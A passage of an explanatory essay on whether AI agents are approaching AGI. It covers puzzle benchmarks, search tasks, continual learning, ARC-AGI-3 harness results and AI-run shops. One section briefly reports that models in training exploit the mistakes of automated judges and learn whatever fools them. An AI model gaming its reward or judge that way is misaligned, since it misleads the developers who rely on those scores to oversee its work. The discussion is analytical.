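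The reasoning models solved small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts that they also wrote much less once a puzzle was too hard for them. On the easiest versions, models without reasoning often did better and used less text.

Critics objected that the test confused difficulty with length. Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, and the models had to write out every one. Even a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake in only 36% of attempts. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and nearly all their answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens. This second test was preliminary, and the models may have remembered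 the program, because Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses.

River Crossing had a worse problem: some of its larger versions have no solution, and models were marked wrong for not solving them. Apple's researchers responded by setting those versions aside and pointing out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. An 11-move answer fits easily within any output limit, so neither objection explains this failure. They also gave models the full algorithm for Tower of Hanoi and for the checkers puzzle, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

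This fits Marcus's claim less neatly than it first appears. Tower of Hanoi must be among the most familiar puzzles in the training data, and models made more than a hundred correct moves in it but failed short versions of River Crossing. The *Comment* explains the difference by the number of choices at each step. Hanoi's next move follows from a simple rule, while River Crossing requires a search among several moves, most of which break a constraint. River Crossing probably also appears less often in the training data, which would support Marcus's claim. The results can't distinguish between these two explanations. The collapse on Hanoi mainly shows that models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out a long routine by hand, which an agent with a command line would leave to a program.

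### When the model has to find the facts

Puzzles and mathematics problems give the solver all the information needed, which tasks at work rarely do. *GSM-AGENT* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this matters by separating the grade-school questions in GSM8K from the facts needed to answer them. A normal problem might give the prices of flour and chocolate and ask how much Laura spent. In the new version, the model sees only the question and has to search for the prices, which are in separate receipts in a database of 32,315 documents.

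OpenAI's o3 solved 68% of these problems and GPT-5 solved 67%. GPT-5 scored about 33 points higher when it was given all the documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38% and DeepSeek-V3 solved 19%. The arithmetic was rarely the difficulty. GPT-5 found every relevant document in just 52% of cases, so it must sometimes have answered correctly from incomplete information.

Better models searched more, but telling three weaker models to keep searching barely improved their scores. Success was associated with returning to an earlier line of search after trying something else, such as going back to Laura's receipts after learning that she had also bought eggs. Some models almost never did this. Reasoning models are well known for going back in this way when they work on a self-contained problem, but in these models the habit had evidently not carried over to searching.

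Lack of skill explains only part of the 33 points. There were 12% of the problems that no model solved, and some of those may be faulty, since a language model wrote the documents. Zhu and colleagues also removed the person's name from 30% of the documents to prevent easy searches. Still, the problems are simple enough for a child, and the result clearly shows ability that depends on how the task is presented.

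This gap may close quickly, because the answers are numbers and developers can train on them. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model on 200 questions that it had to answer with a search tool. The hardest kind resembled "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", where the second search depends on the result of the first. Of 100 such questions, with 64 attempts at each, the trained model solved five that the base model could not, and failed one that the base model could solve. This difference could be luck, because if gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison with a model that learned by copying expert searches on the same 200 training questions. It failed on nine questions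 that the reinforcement-learning model could solve, and solved only one that the reinforcement-learning model could not. Wu and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics, where imitation widened or preserved the range of problems a model could solve on all six tests, so neither method is better everywhere.

Zhai and colleagues also tested their model on 100 mathematics problems before and after training it to search. The training included no mathematics, and the model solved 84 problems both times. The experiment used a small model and 200 practice questions, so it is weak evidence about what AI companies' much larger training runs do, but few experiments test the premise so directly.

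### The mathematics of 2026

Large models have since gone far beyond grade-school problems. During 2026 they saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test, and solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model can't have memorized the solution to an open problem unless an old paper contained it and nobody had noticed. The strong version of Marcus's claim, that such models can only rearrange familiar answers, is therefore hard to maintain in mathematics. The pass@k dispute also matters less when a model proves something no person had proved, even if its base model would have found the proof in ten million attempts.

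OpenAI has claimed further results that outside mathematicians have yet to review. How much weight they deserve depends on how the proofs are written. If a proof is in a formal language, software can check every step, and a reader only needs to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. An expert has to check an ordinary written proof, and one wrong step anywhere in a long argument can invalidate it.

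Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. The problem statement is complete, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and the correctness of a formal proof doesn't depend on who reads it. Programming has some of these features, and wholesale strategy has hardly any. The results of 2026 are good evidence that models can surpass experts in fields with all these features, but much weaker evidence about how well they can run a shop.

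Agents have also become better at work that is hard to check. They complete more freelance projects than in 2025, and METR rates their designs for new AI tests more highly than it did a year earlier. But companies have been using larger base models, human feedback and better harnesses at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from training on checkable tasks. A clean experiment would train one copy of a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone, leave another copy as it was, and have experts grade business plans from both without knowing which copy wrote them.

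### Rewards for work that is hard to check

If skill doesn't carry over by itself, developers can try to build a reward for the other work. One method is a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model applies to each answer. For the wholesale plan, the criteria might be that the sums are right, that the plan names likely customers and that it allows for late payment. Each of these is easier to judge than whether the plan is good. But a plan can meet every criterion and still be a bad idea, for example because the town already has two wholesalers.

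Models are also much more likely to exploit a judge's mistakes in training than in testing. The Center for AI Safety's automatic judge, for example, passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human judges did. Even if it recognized every good project, people would have rejected about two thirds of the projects it passed. If a developer had used its verdicts as rewards, most of the rewarded work would have been bad, and the model would have learned to produce more of whatever fooled the judge.

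*SARL* rewards the structure of a model's reasoning rather than its answer. This removes the need for an answer key, but a well-organized argument can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Checking only the outcome can reward bad reasoning that happens to produce the right answer. Sang and colleagues warn that agents doing research on the open web may earn rewards for spurious connections. An agent that copies a correct guess from a forum gets the same reward as one that finds the original data, and training then makes it more likely to rely on forums.

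David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should rely less on human judgement and learn mainly from their own interaction with the world, with rewards based on measured consequences. Yue and colleagues suggest that such interaction could take models past the limits they found, because current training usually gives a model one verdict on one answer, while an agent could act, see what happens and try something else.

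For the shop, this would turn some uncheckable questions into checkable ones. In a planning document, whether a lower price for headphones brings in more profit is a matter of opinion, but an agent that shows two prices to different customers can find out within a week. The wholesale decision remains hard because its consequences arrive slowly and only once. If the agent aimed for a faster result, such as higher sales this month, it might learn to send daily emails that raise sales now but annoy customers and drive them away next year. Practising in a simulated shop would be quicker and cheaper, but only useful to the extent that the simulated customers behave like real ones.

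An agent that learns from running a shop also has to keep what it learns. Today's agents can run a price test and act on the result the same afternoon, but without continual learning they may lose the result and repeat the test a month later.

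## Whether agents can learn unfamiliar tasks and remember them

More training on mathematics and code may not stop an agent from forgetting the result of its own price test. Some critics go further and argue that today's agents lack whole abilities and that no harness can supply them. If they are right, improving these agents won't be enough to reach AGI, although agents could still be part of it.

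### What the critics find missing

In his October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy listed four problems with agents. They weren't intelligent enough, weren't multimodal enough (able to work with images and sound as well as text), couldn't use a computer properly, and had no continual learning. He called the problems tractable but difficult. His estimate of a decade was an intuition based on some 15 years of watching how other people's predictions turned out.

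Karpathy soon changed his mind about coding agents. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% of it to agents in December. He still found that they built on wrong assumptions without checking them and didn't ask when something was unclear. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* uses the reversal to illustrate how abruptly opinion swung towards earlier dates for AGI. By the autumn of 2026, Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reported Karpathy as saying that the best agents could do in weeks what had taken very experienced professionals years. His praise was for highly technical work, though, and isn't a new forecast of when AGI will arrive. Of the four problems he had seen in agents, computer use and intelligence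 have clearly improved since 2025, but an agent's weights still don't change between jobs.

Patel thinks this last problem matters most. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours getting language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his show. He rated their work five out of ten, which he found impressive, but it never got better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. Patel concludes that people are useful at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build context and learn from their failures.

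Patel compared the problem to teaching a child the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing, hearing the result and adjusting. He imagined instead that each student gets one attempt, and after the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong for the next one, who has never held a saxophone either. No set of instructions would be good enough to teach a student to play this way. Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, however much data companies collected about the work. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

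Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that for most useful tasks the bottleneck was something other than learning on the job. In mid-2025, agents couldn't match a programmer who had three hours for a job. A newcomer learns little about a firm in three hours, so the agents must have been failing for other reasons. He also suspected that ordinary further training would fix the trouble Patel had with transcripts, and that nobody had yet made such training easy for customers to do. His objection was good at the time, but it weakens as agents get better at short jobs, because their failure to retain what they learn then accounts for more of the remaining gap between them and an employee.

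Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, objects to the basic design. He argues that learning to predict text doesn't give a language model a model of the world, meaning an internal representation of how things behave that lets a system predict the results of its actions. Somebody who pushes a glass towards the edge of a table expects it to fall without putting this into words. LeCun wants machines to learn such models largely from video and interaction, and to plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. If he is right, longer contexts and better notes won't help much, because they only give the model more text. Agüera y Arcas's point that a model has to encode some physics to continue a physics solution partly answers this objection, but it only covers physics that somebody has written down.

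### What becomes of one correction

Whether an agent "learns" depends on where it stores new information. For example, an agent works for a firm whose supplier sends every invoice twice. On Monday the agent is about to pay the second copy when the manager writes, "That's a duplicate. They always send two."

The correction is now in the context, the text the model reads before each action, so it takes effect at once. When another pair of invoices arrives an hour later, the agent pays only one. Karpathy compares the context to working memory, and the knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Patel calculated the difference for Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion weights. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can hold about 0.07 bits per training token. For each token in the context, the model stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results,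 or 35 million times as much.

By Wednesday the conversation is too long, and the harness compacts it into a summary. The summary may include the fact that the agent processed the supplier's invoices but leave out the warning. Patel had this problem with Claude Code, which would undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. If the conversation ends on Friday, the correction is gone by the following Monday.

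An agent can save what it learns in a file if its harness lets it keep one. Suppose it writes, "This supplier sends invoices twice. Pay once." The next week it can use that note if the harness loads the file or the agent thinks to search it, but it retains nothing it didn't write down. If the firm has meanwhile placed two identical orders, four invoices arrive, and an agent that follows the note literally leaves a genuine bill unpaid. A clerk would probably have noticed by then, without being told, that duplicates carry the same order number.

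A better note would solve this, since an order number is easy to write down. Notes therefore work better for invoices than for playing the saxophone. They also work well for programming, where most of what matters is already text. They work worst for skills that people can't put into words, such as knowing which moment of a two-hour interview will make a good clip.

The developer could store the correction in the model's weights by training the model on it. The agent could then act on it next Monday without any note. Training on many such cases might also teach it what the manager left unsaid, such as a habit of comparing order numbers. But the manager has supplied one example, and reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts and a way of checking them. The model might learn too little from the example, or it might overgeneralize and start withholding payment from suppliers who never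 send duplicates. New training can also damage skills the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. And because thousands of customers share the same weights, the firm would need its own version. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a memory could be a small set of additional weights that keeps changing with experience while the main model stays the same.

None of this training happens in an ordinary agent today. After a week, the firm has either a note or nothing.

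### Progress on learning after training

Patel could imagine a model that turned a customer's feedback into practice problems and trained on them, but he thought this would be very hard to build. Greenblatt is more hopeful because he thinks people at work mostly notice whether something went well and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI systems are worse than people at judging their own success, especially once training rewards them for judging themselves favourably, and they learn less from each case. He considers both to be differences of degree, and both have been shrinking.

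One of the people behind *AI 2027* also answered Patel, putting even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's forecast. He expected automated programmers to speed up research that would otherwise take until 2032. *AI 2027* itself describes gradual progress rather than a single breakthrough. Companies retrain their models on records of recent work every week and eventually every day, and later replace this with more elegant methods. With weekly retraining, the invoice agent would learn about the duplicates over the weekend if the firm agreed to hand over its records. His forecast depends on automated programmers speeding up the research, but agents have so far been weakest at the open-ended research that a new learning method requires.

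Richard Sutton, who joined David Silver in arguing for learning from experience, has founded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they believe the world is too complex for any agent or simulator to capture in advance, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps replacing a few of a network's least useful units with fresh ones. The algorithm is known mainly as a remedy for a different problem, in which a network that trains for too long loses its capacity to learn anything new. It is an open question whether it also protects old skills in a model with hundreds of billions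 of weights.

The progress users could see in 2026 came mostly from better handling of context and notes. Codex compacts long conversations, and the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop did better once it had proper customer records. These gains are real, but they don't answer Patel's objection, because Patel was writing about a tool that already compacted its context.

### A zero for long-term memory

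The best-known attempt to measure the gap is the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. These are the scores out of 10 for each ability:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
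| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The storage tasks resemble everyday requests, such as asking for the name of a person the system met yesterday, a grocery list from an earlier conversation, or a balance sheet in the format the team agreed on this week. One task requires the system to keep applying a correction without a reminder, which is what the manager wants for the invoices. The total score more than doubled between the two models, but the storage score stayed at zero.

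GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning also include a zero for adaptation, where the player sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right. Its vision score includes another zero, for visual reasoning, such as working out which flat shape folds into a given cube. If LeCun's objection is right, we would expect weaknesses like these, but they could equally come from too little training on pictures.

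Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and search tools "capability contortions", because a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. Loading a firm's whole correspondence into the context imitates a memory, but it takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails when a task builds up context over days or weeks. Their criticism seems too strict for some of their own examples. Anyone can keep a grocery list in a text file, and an agent that does so seems to deserve some credit. The criticism fits the balance sheet example better, since the team may have discussed the format for an hour without writing it down.

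The total treats every ability as equally important. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could collect nine points for speed, retain nothing from one session to the next, and still look fairly general. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that punish imbalance:

score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

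Each s is the score for one ability, and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and with p = −1 the harmonic mean. A system with only two abilities, at 90% and 10%, would score 50%, 30% and 18% on the three versions. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. His 58% for GPT-5 is slightly higher than the published total.

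The idea is sensible, but the number depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of the full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% of the full score would give about 39% for the same test results. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test, but the two percentages measure different things and could easily agree by chance.

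The disagreement here is smaller than it looks from the competing numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. Employers mainly need to know whether a job requires the missing ability. Keeping a firm's books, for example, requires remembering last week's work, while translating a contract hardly does.

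### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests measure the ability to cope with an unfamiliar task, which the critics also consider missing. The 2019 original consists of small coloured grids. The player sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, which takes a person about 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, combines several rules and takes a person about five minutes. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winners of the 2025 competition scored only 24%, and that the top entries proposed a solution, checked it and revised it in a loop.

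Both tests lost their value as measures of how well models handle unfamiliar tasks, because a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* cites a clue that something like this had happened, perhaps unintentionally. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think identified the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the puzzles' official colour code, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test.

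In the new version, the player faces a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to explore, build a model of how the game behaves, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are for the competition.

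To set the human baseline, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two completed every level at the first attempt. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. For each level, the baseline is the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

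A model's score for a level is

(moves in the human baseline ÷ moves by the model)²

up to a limit slightly above 1. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes five fifteenths, so a model that matches people on three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

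When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok-4.20 with 0.10%. The squaring doesn't explain these low scores, because a model that finished every level in four times the human number of moves would still have scored about 6%. These models can hardly have got past the opening levels. Under the standard conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% and, in September, GPT-6 Astra 62.7%.

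### Astra with two harnesses

Astra's other score, 99.9%, comes from what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, the harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. With the Standard harness, the model takes from one turn to the next only the notes it chooses to write. The scores are for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
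|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row. With reasoning switched off, Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. A model that isn't reasoning should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit in that row probably comes from access to the game's history. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it was also 3.66 times as fast with the adapter and used about half as many tokens.

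The notes that Astra wrote help to explain how it plays. It invented a shorthand for each game, somewhat like algebra. In one game it recorded the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to mechanisms that it identified by colour. In another it noted the turn, its coordinates, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models do similar things, but less precisely. When a third harness allowed Astra to run code, it wrote programs for finding its way through a maze, for combat, for moving guards and for checking its predictions against what happened in the game.

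This is a problem for the strong form of LeCun's objection. A program that predicts a guard's next position and corrects itself when it is wrong is a model of a world, even if the world is tiny and the model is text. LeCun could answer that a grid with exact rules is the easiest possible case, and that nobody can write such a program for the behaviour of a glass on a crowded table.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. Models that understand a game tend to play it about as efficiently as people do, and the others don't solve it. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

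The move count, though, leaves out the computing that Astra does between moves. At that setting, the 55 games cost $17,332, or about $315 each, while a human participant cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Under the foundation's definition, AGI must learn as efficiently as a person, and Astra does so in these games only if efficiency is measured by experience. Keeping the games private also doesn't rule out that a developer trained its model on thousands of games of the same general type, which would be another kind of experience.

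### Whether the model or the system has the ability

Some harnesses contain part of the solution. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such scores measure the insight of the people who built the harness.

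The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains nothing about the games. It keeps the record of earlier turns, which would be just as useful for repairing software or planning a conference. It also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, since a human player doesn't forget after each move why she made it. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future AGI to manage with the Standard harness, where the model must select what to write down. This is a reasonable test, but it measures note-taking as well as learning.

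For practical use, an agent's ability is that of the whole system, just as an accountant's ability includes what she can do with spreadsheets. For claims about AGI, a better test seems to be whether the unchanged system could handle a task its designers never considered. The Duke harness fails that test, while the Provider Adapter plausibly passes it. The boundary between the model and the rest of the system also moves, as it did when chain-of-thought prompting became part of the training of reasoning models.

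Astra's results therefore refute part of the critics' objection, because a general harness supplied a memory good enough for learning a new task within a single session. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia likewise took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so the effect isn't unique to OpenAI. The games don't test learning over weeks, so that part of the objection remains.

### Why a game is not a job

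People who solved one of these games typically needed about eight minutes. ARC Prize made the games as different from one another as it could. It treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. Remembering the last game therefore helps a player very little in the next, whereas an employee's second month is easier than the first largely because the work is similar.

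The games also respond to every move immediately and consistently, so a player who misunderstands a rule can see the mistake within seconds. The accounting agent that wrongly treats an invoice as a duplicate learns of it only when the supplier sends a reminder three weeks later, and by then its reasons are probably gone from the context. Every game also has a definite way of winning. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes the first ARC-AGI test on related grounds, because requiring each puzzle to have a single correct solution makes it a very particular kind of problem. A manager who wants the books "in good order" hasn't defined what would count as success, and may later change her mind about it.

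Karpathy had doubts of this kind long before ARC-AGI-3. When he was at OpenAI in its early years, much of the field was training agents on video games, and he didn't see how that would lead to an agent that could do a job like accounting. He worked instead on agents that operated web pages, but it was far too early, because there were no good language models to build on.

ARC Prize accepts that its games don't capture the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It is considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation in its next tests, but neither evaluation would check for what Patel is asking for. A direct test would be to give an agent the same bookkeeping job for six months, correct each mistake once, and count how often the agent repeated it.

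## Whether reasoning models and agents are a distinct intermediate stage

An agent that masters an unfamiliar game in one session but may repeat a bookkeeping mistake it made last month fits neither of the usual categories, narrow AI and AGI. Yuli Ban, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues that such systems form a separate category, which he calls artificial expert intelligence. If he is right, agents could keep improving within that category for years without getting closer to AGI.

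### General capability and general function

Ban had been thinking about such a category for several years before he made the case for it in a LessWrong post dated 2 February 2020, with OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 in mind. He admitted that he knew little about machine learning and might be wrong about all of it. He hypothesised that between AI that does one thing and AI that does everything, there is an architecture that can learn generally within a limited field. One example was DeepMind's MuZero, which had mastered more than 50 games, though he believed it needed retraining for each. Another was GPT-2, which produced only text, but text can be a poem, a film script, a tune in a suitable notation or a chess move.

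Ban also wanted to correct a forecasting habit in which people decided that a task required AGI, assumed that AGI was 50 years away, and concluded that the task was 50 years away too. He gave the example of generating a five-minute video of a realistic person talking. Companies have since built convincing video generators without building AGI, so the warning was sound. But it would hold even without a third category, because it only requires that people misjudge which tasks need general intelligence.

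His restatement, which GreaterWrong's *Narrow AI* dates to 5 January 2026, adds a distinction between general capability and general function. A system has general capability if it can do many different tasks, and general function if it can also handle whatever goes wrong while it does them. Ban thinks today's language models have general capability but lack general function. He says the same of Gato, a DeepMind model from 2022 that could perform 604 tasks but couldn't go on to learn new kinds of task.

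At a supermarket checkout, the scanner reads clean barcodes, and the clerk deals with the crushed tomato, the missing label and the angry customer. Ban calls this partial automation. Universal task automation, his test for AGI, would need no clerk. In his factory example, a robot arm picks widgets off a belt until one falls and rolls under a table. Current AI reports an error, keeps grabbing at empty air or at best calls a worker. A system with general function would notice the problem, stop, work out where the widget had gone, plan how to retrieve it (or start a clean-up procedure), and resume.

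Ban expects the change from one to the other to be abrupt. He compares it to liquid helium, which suddenly begins to flow without friction when it gets cold enough. As long as people have to handle the exceptions, the system has friction, whether it automates 20% of the tasks or 80%. Once the system can handle the exceptions itself, it can do every task in every job.

### The argument in steps

Ban doesn't set out his argument formally, but it seems to need four premises:

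1. Today's models do too many things to be narrow AI and too few to be AGI.
2. Systems that fit neither category form one distinct kind.
3. What separates this kind from AGI is general function, which more tasks and more computing power won't supply.
4. A system that acquires general function acquires it for nearly all tasks at once.

The first premise is hardly controversial, but the second doesn't follow from it. A town of 40,000 people is too big to be a village and too small to be a city, but nobody treats towns of that size as a distinct kind of settlement. The tag description in *Narrow AI* treats generality as a matter of degree, with language models having a fairly large degree of it and future systems possibly having more than people do.

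To show that the intermediate stage is a distinct kind, Ban would need evidence of a gap. For example, systems might cluster at a similar level of general function regardless of how many tasks they can do, with hardly any at higher levels. Or developers might be able to add abilities without limit but have to change the architecture to improve how systems recover from unexpected problems.

Ban's earlier *Types of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) suggests how easily the boundaries between stages can shift. It divides AI into five grades, two of which fall between a pocket calculator and a machine with human abilities. "Strong narrow" AI, such as Apple's Siri, can learn within its field, while "weak general" AI can apply what it has learned to something new. A program that has worked out how to bake a cake is weakly general if it uses that knowledge to make brownies, but still narrow if it has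 to start from nothing. Today's agents fit both descriptions. They easily apply knowledge of cakes to brownies within a conversation, but they lose what they learned there by the next conversation unless somebody saved a note.

In the 2017 piece, Ban also wrote that weak general AI would put us on the verge of strong general AI, with only "the proper power and training" missing. By 2020 he had rejected this view. He disliked the term "proto-AGI" because it implied that more power would be enough, whereas he thought the obstacle was the architecture. Neither post proposes an experiment that would show which view is right.

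### What would count against a distinct kind

Agents can recover from some errors and not others. Ban wrote in January 2026 that he had yet to see a coding program that could think through and fix its code without a human telling it about the mistake. That was too strong, because Codex could already repair code after a failed test with nobody watching. But agents often miss mistakes that no test reveals, as with the second discount code in the online shop. This mixed record is evidence against treating general function as a single property that agents lack, since they should then fail at all kinds of recovery until a new design appeared.

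Results on unfamiliar games support the same conclusion. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score under standard conditions rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, with intermediate scores along the way. Ban's signs of general function include predicting future states and coping with situations outside the training data, and these games require both to some extent. Ban could fairly reply that small games with fixed rules contain very little chaos, but general function would then depend on how much chaos a system can handle, which is a matter of degree.

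Another problem with his threshold of every task in every job is that people don't meet it. A shop assistant whose till catches fire calls the fire brigade, which doesn't show that she lacks general intelligence. Many agents can already call for help if the test allows it, and if it doesn't, the test requires something well beyond human ability. A more useful version would measure whether a system calls for help about as rarely, and as sensibly, as a competent person in the same job, though this is again a matter of degree.

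Ban also says that we will recognize the transition only after it has happened, and that people will mistake mild changes for it. This may be true, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any gradual improvement as a mild change.

### Why steady progress can look like a jump

The best argument for an abrupt change doesn't need a distinct kind of AI. In Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre notes that a job of 20 steps requires about 97% reliability at each step to come out right half the time. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 3% of steps but notices and repairs some of its mistakes. If r is the share it repairs and k the number of steps, the chance of a correct result is

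(1 − 0.03 × (1 − r))^k

which assumes that mistakes are independent and that any unrepaired mistake ruins the job.

| Share of mistakes the agent repairs | 20-step job succeeds | 100-step job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | 5% |
| 50% | 74% | 22% |
| 90% | 94% | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% |

When an agent improves from repairing half its mistakes to repairing 90%, it goes from failing most long jobs to completing most of them. This could look like Ban's phase change to an employer who sees only the finished work, even though the underlying skill improved gradually. Agents also become reliable at shorter jobs before longer ones, so we should expect many small transitions at different times instead of one big one.

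Ban's point about friction has some force in economics too. A shop whose software handles 95 of the 100 problems that come up in a week still has to pay someone to be there for the other five. The wage disappears only when the last problem does. That works for a shop with one clerk on the premises. It works less well for office work, where one person can supervise several agents from a desk, and halving the number of interventions lets her supervise about twice as many. (Even the helium is less abrupt than it sounds. The share of the liquid that flows without friction starts at zero at the critical temperature and grows as the helium gets colder.)

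### Shops with an agent in charge

Running a business is a good test of general function because so much of the work is handling exceptions. Andon Labs, which built the office shop in Project Vend, has since given an agent a larger business to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on an Anthropic model. The company's founders say the failures are useful because they show how far away full automation is.

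Luna chose the stock, designed the interior and hired the staff. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna then failed to schedule anyone for the opening weekend, contacted its new employees and persuaded one to come in at the last minute. This is quite close to finding the widget under the table, although Luna caused the problem itself.

The later record is worse. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says that the shop was down $62,000 after about four months. The loss by itself proves little, because rent alone would come to $30,000 over that period and new shops often lose money. Luna's handling of time off is much clearer evidence of poor management. It approved every request, and because nobody had checked the rota, some left the shop without staff and forced it to close. One employee said that she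 had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report in September that the shop was still losing money.

An agent running on Google's Gemini showed a similar split when Andon Labs put it in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Andon Labs suspected that the agent's limited context was the cause, since it forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of that context.

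Ban's distinction fits both businesses. The agents could do nearly all of the separate tasks but had trouble handling exceptions and keeping track of things. But the café's trouble seems to have a specific cause, a lack of memory, and Luna's has at least two, forgetfulness and an inability to say no. Developers can work on these separately. If "general function" is a collection of such skills, there is no reason to expect agents to acquire them all at once.

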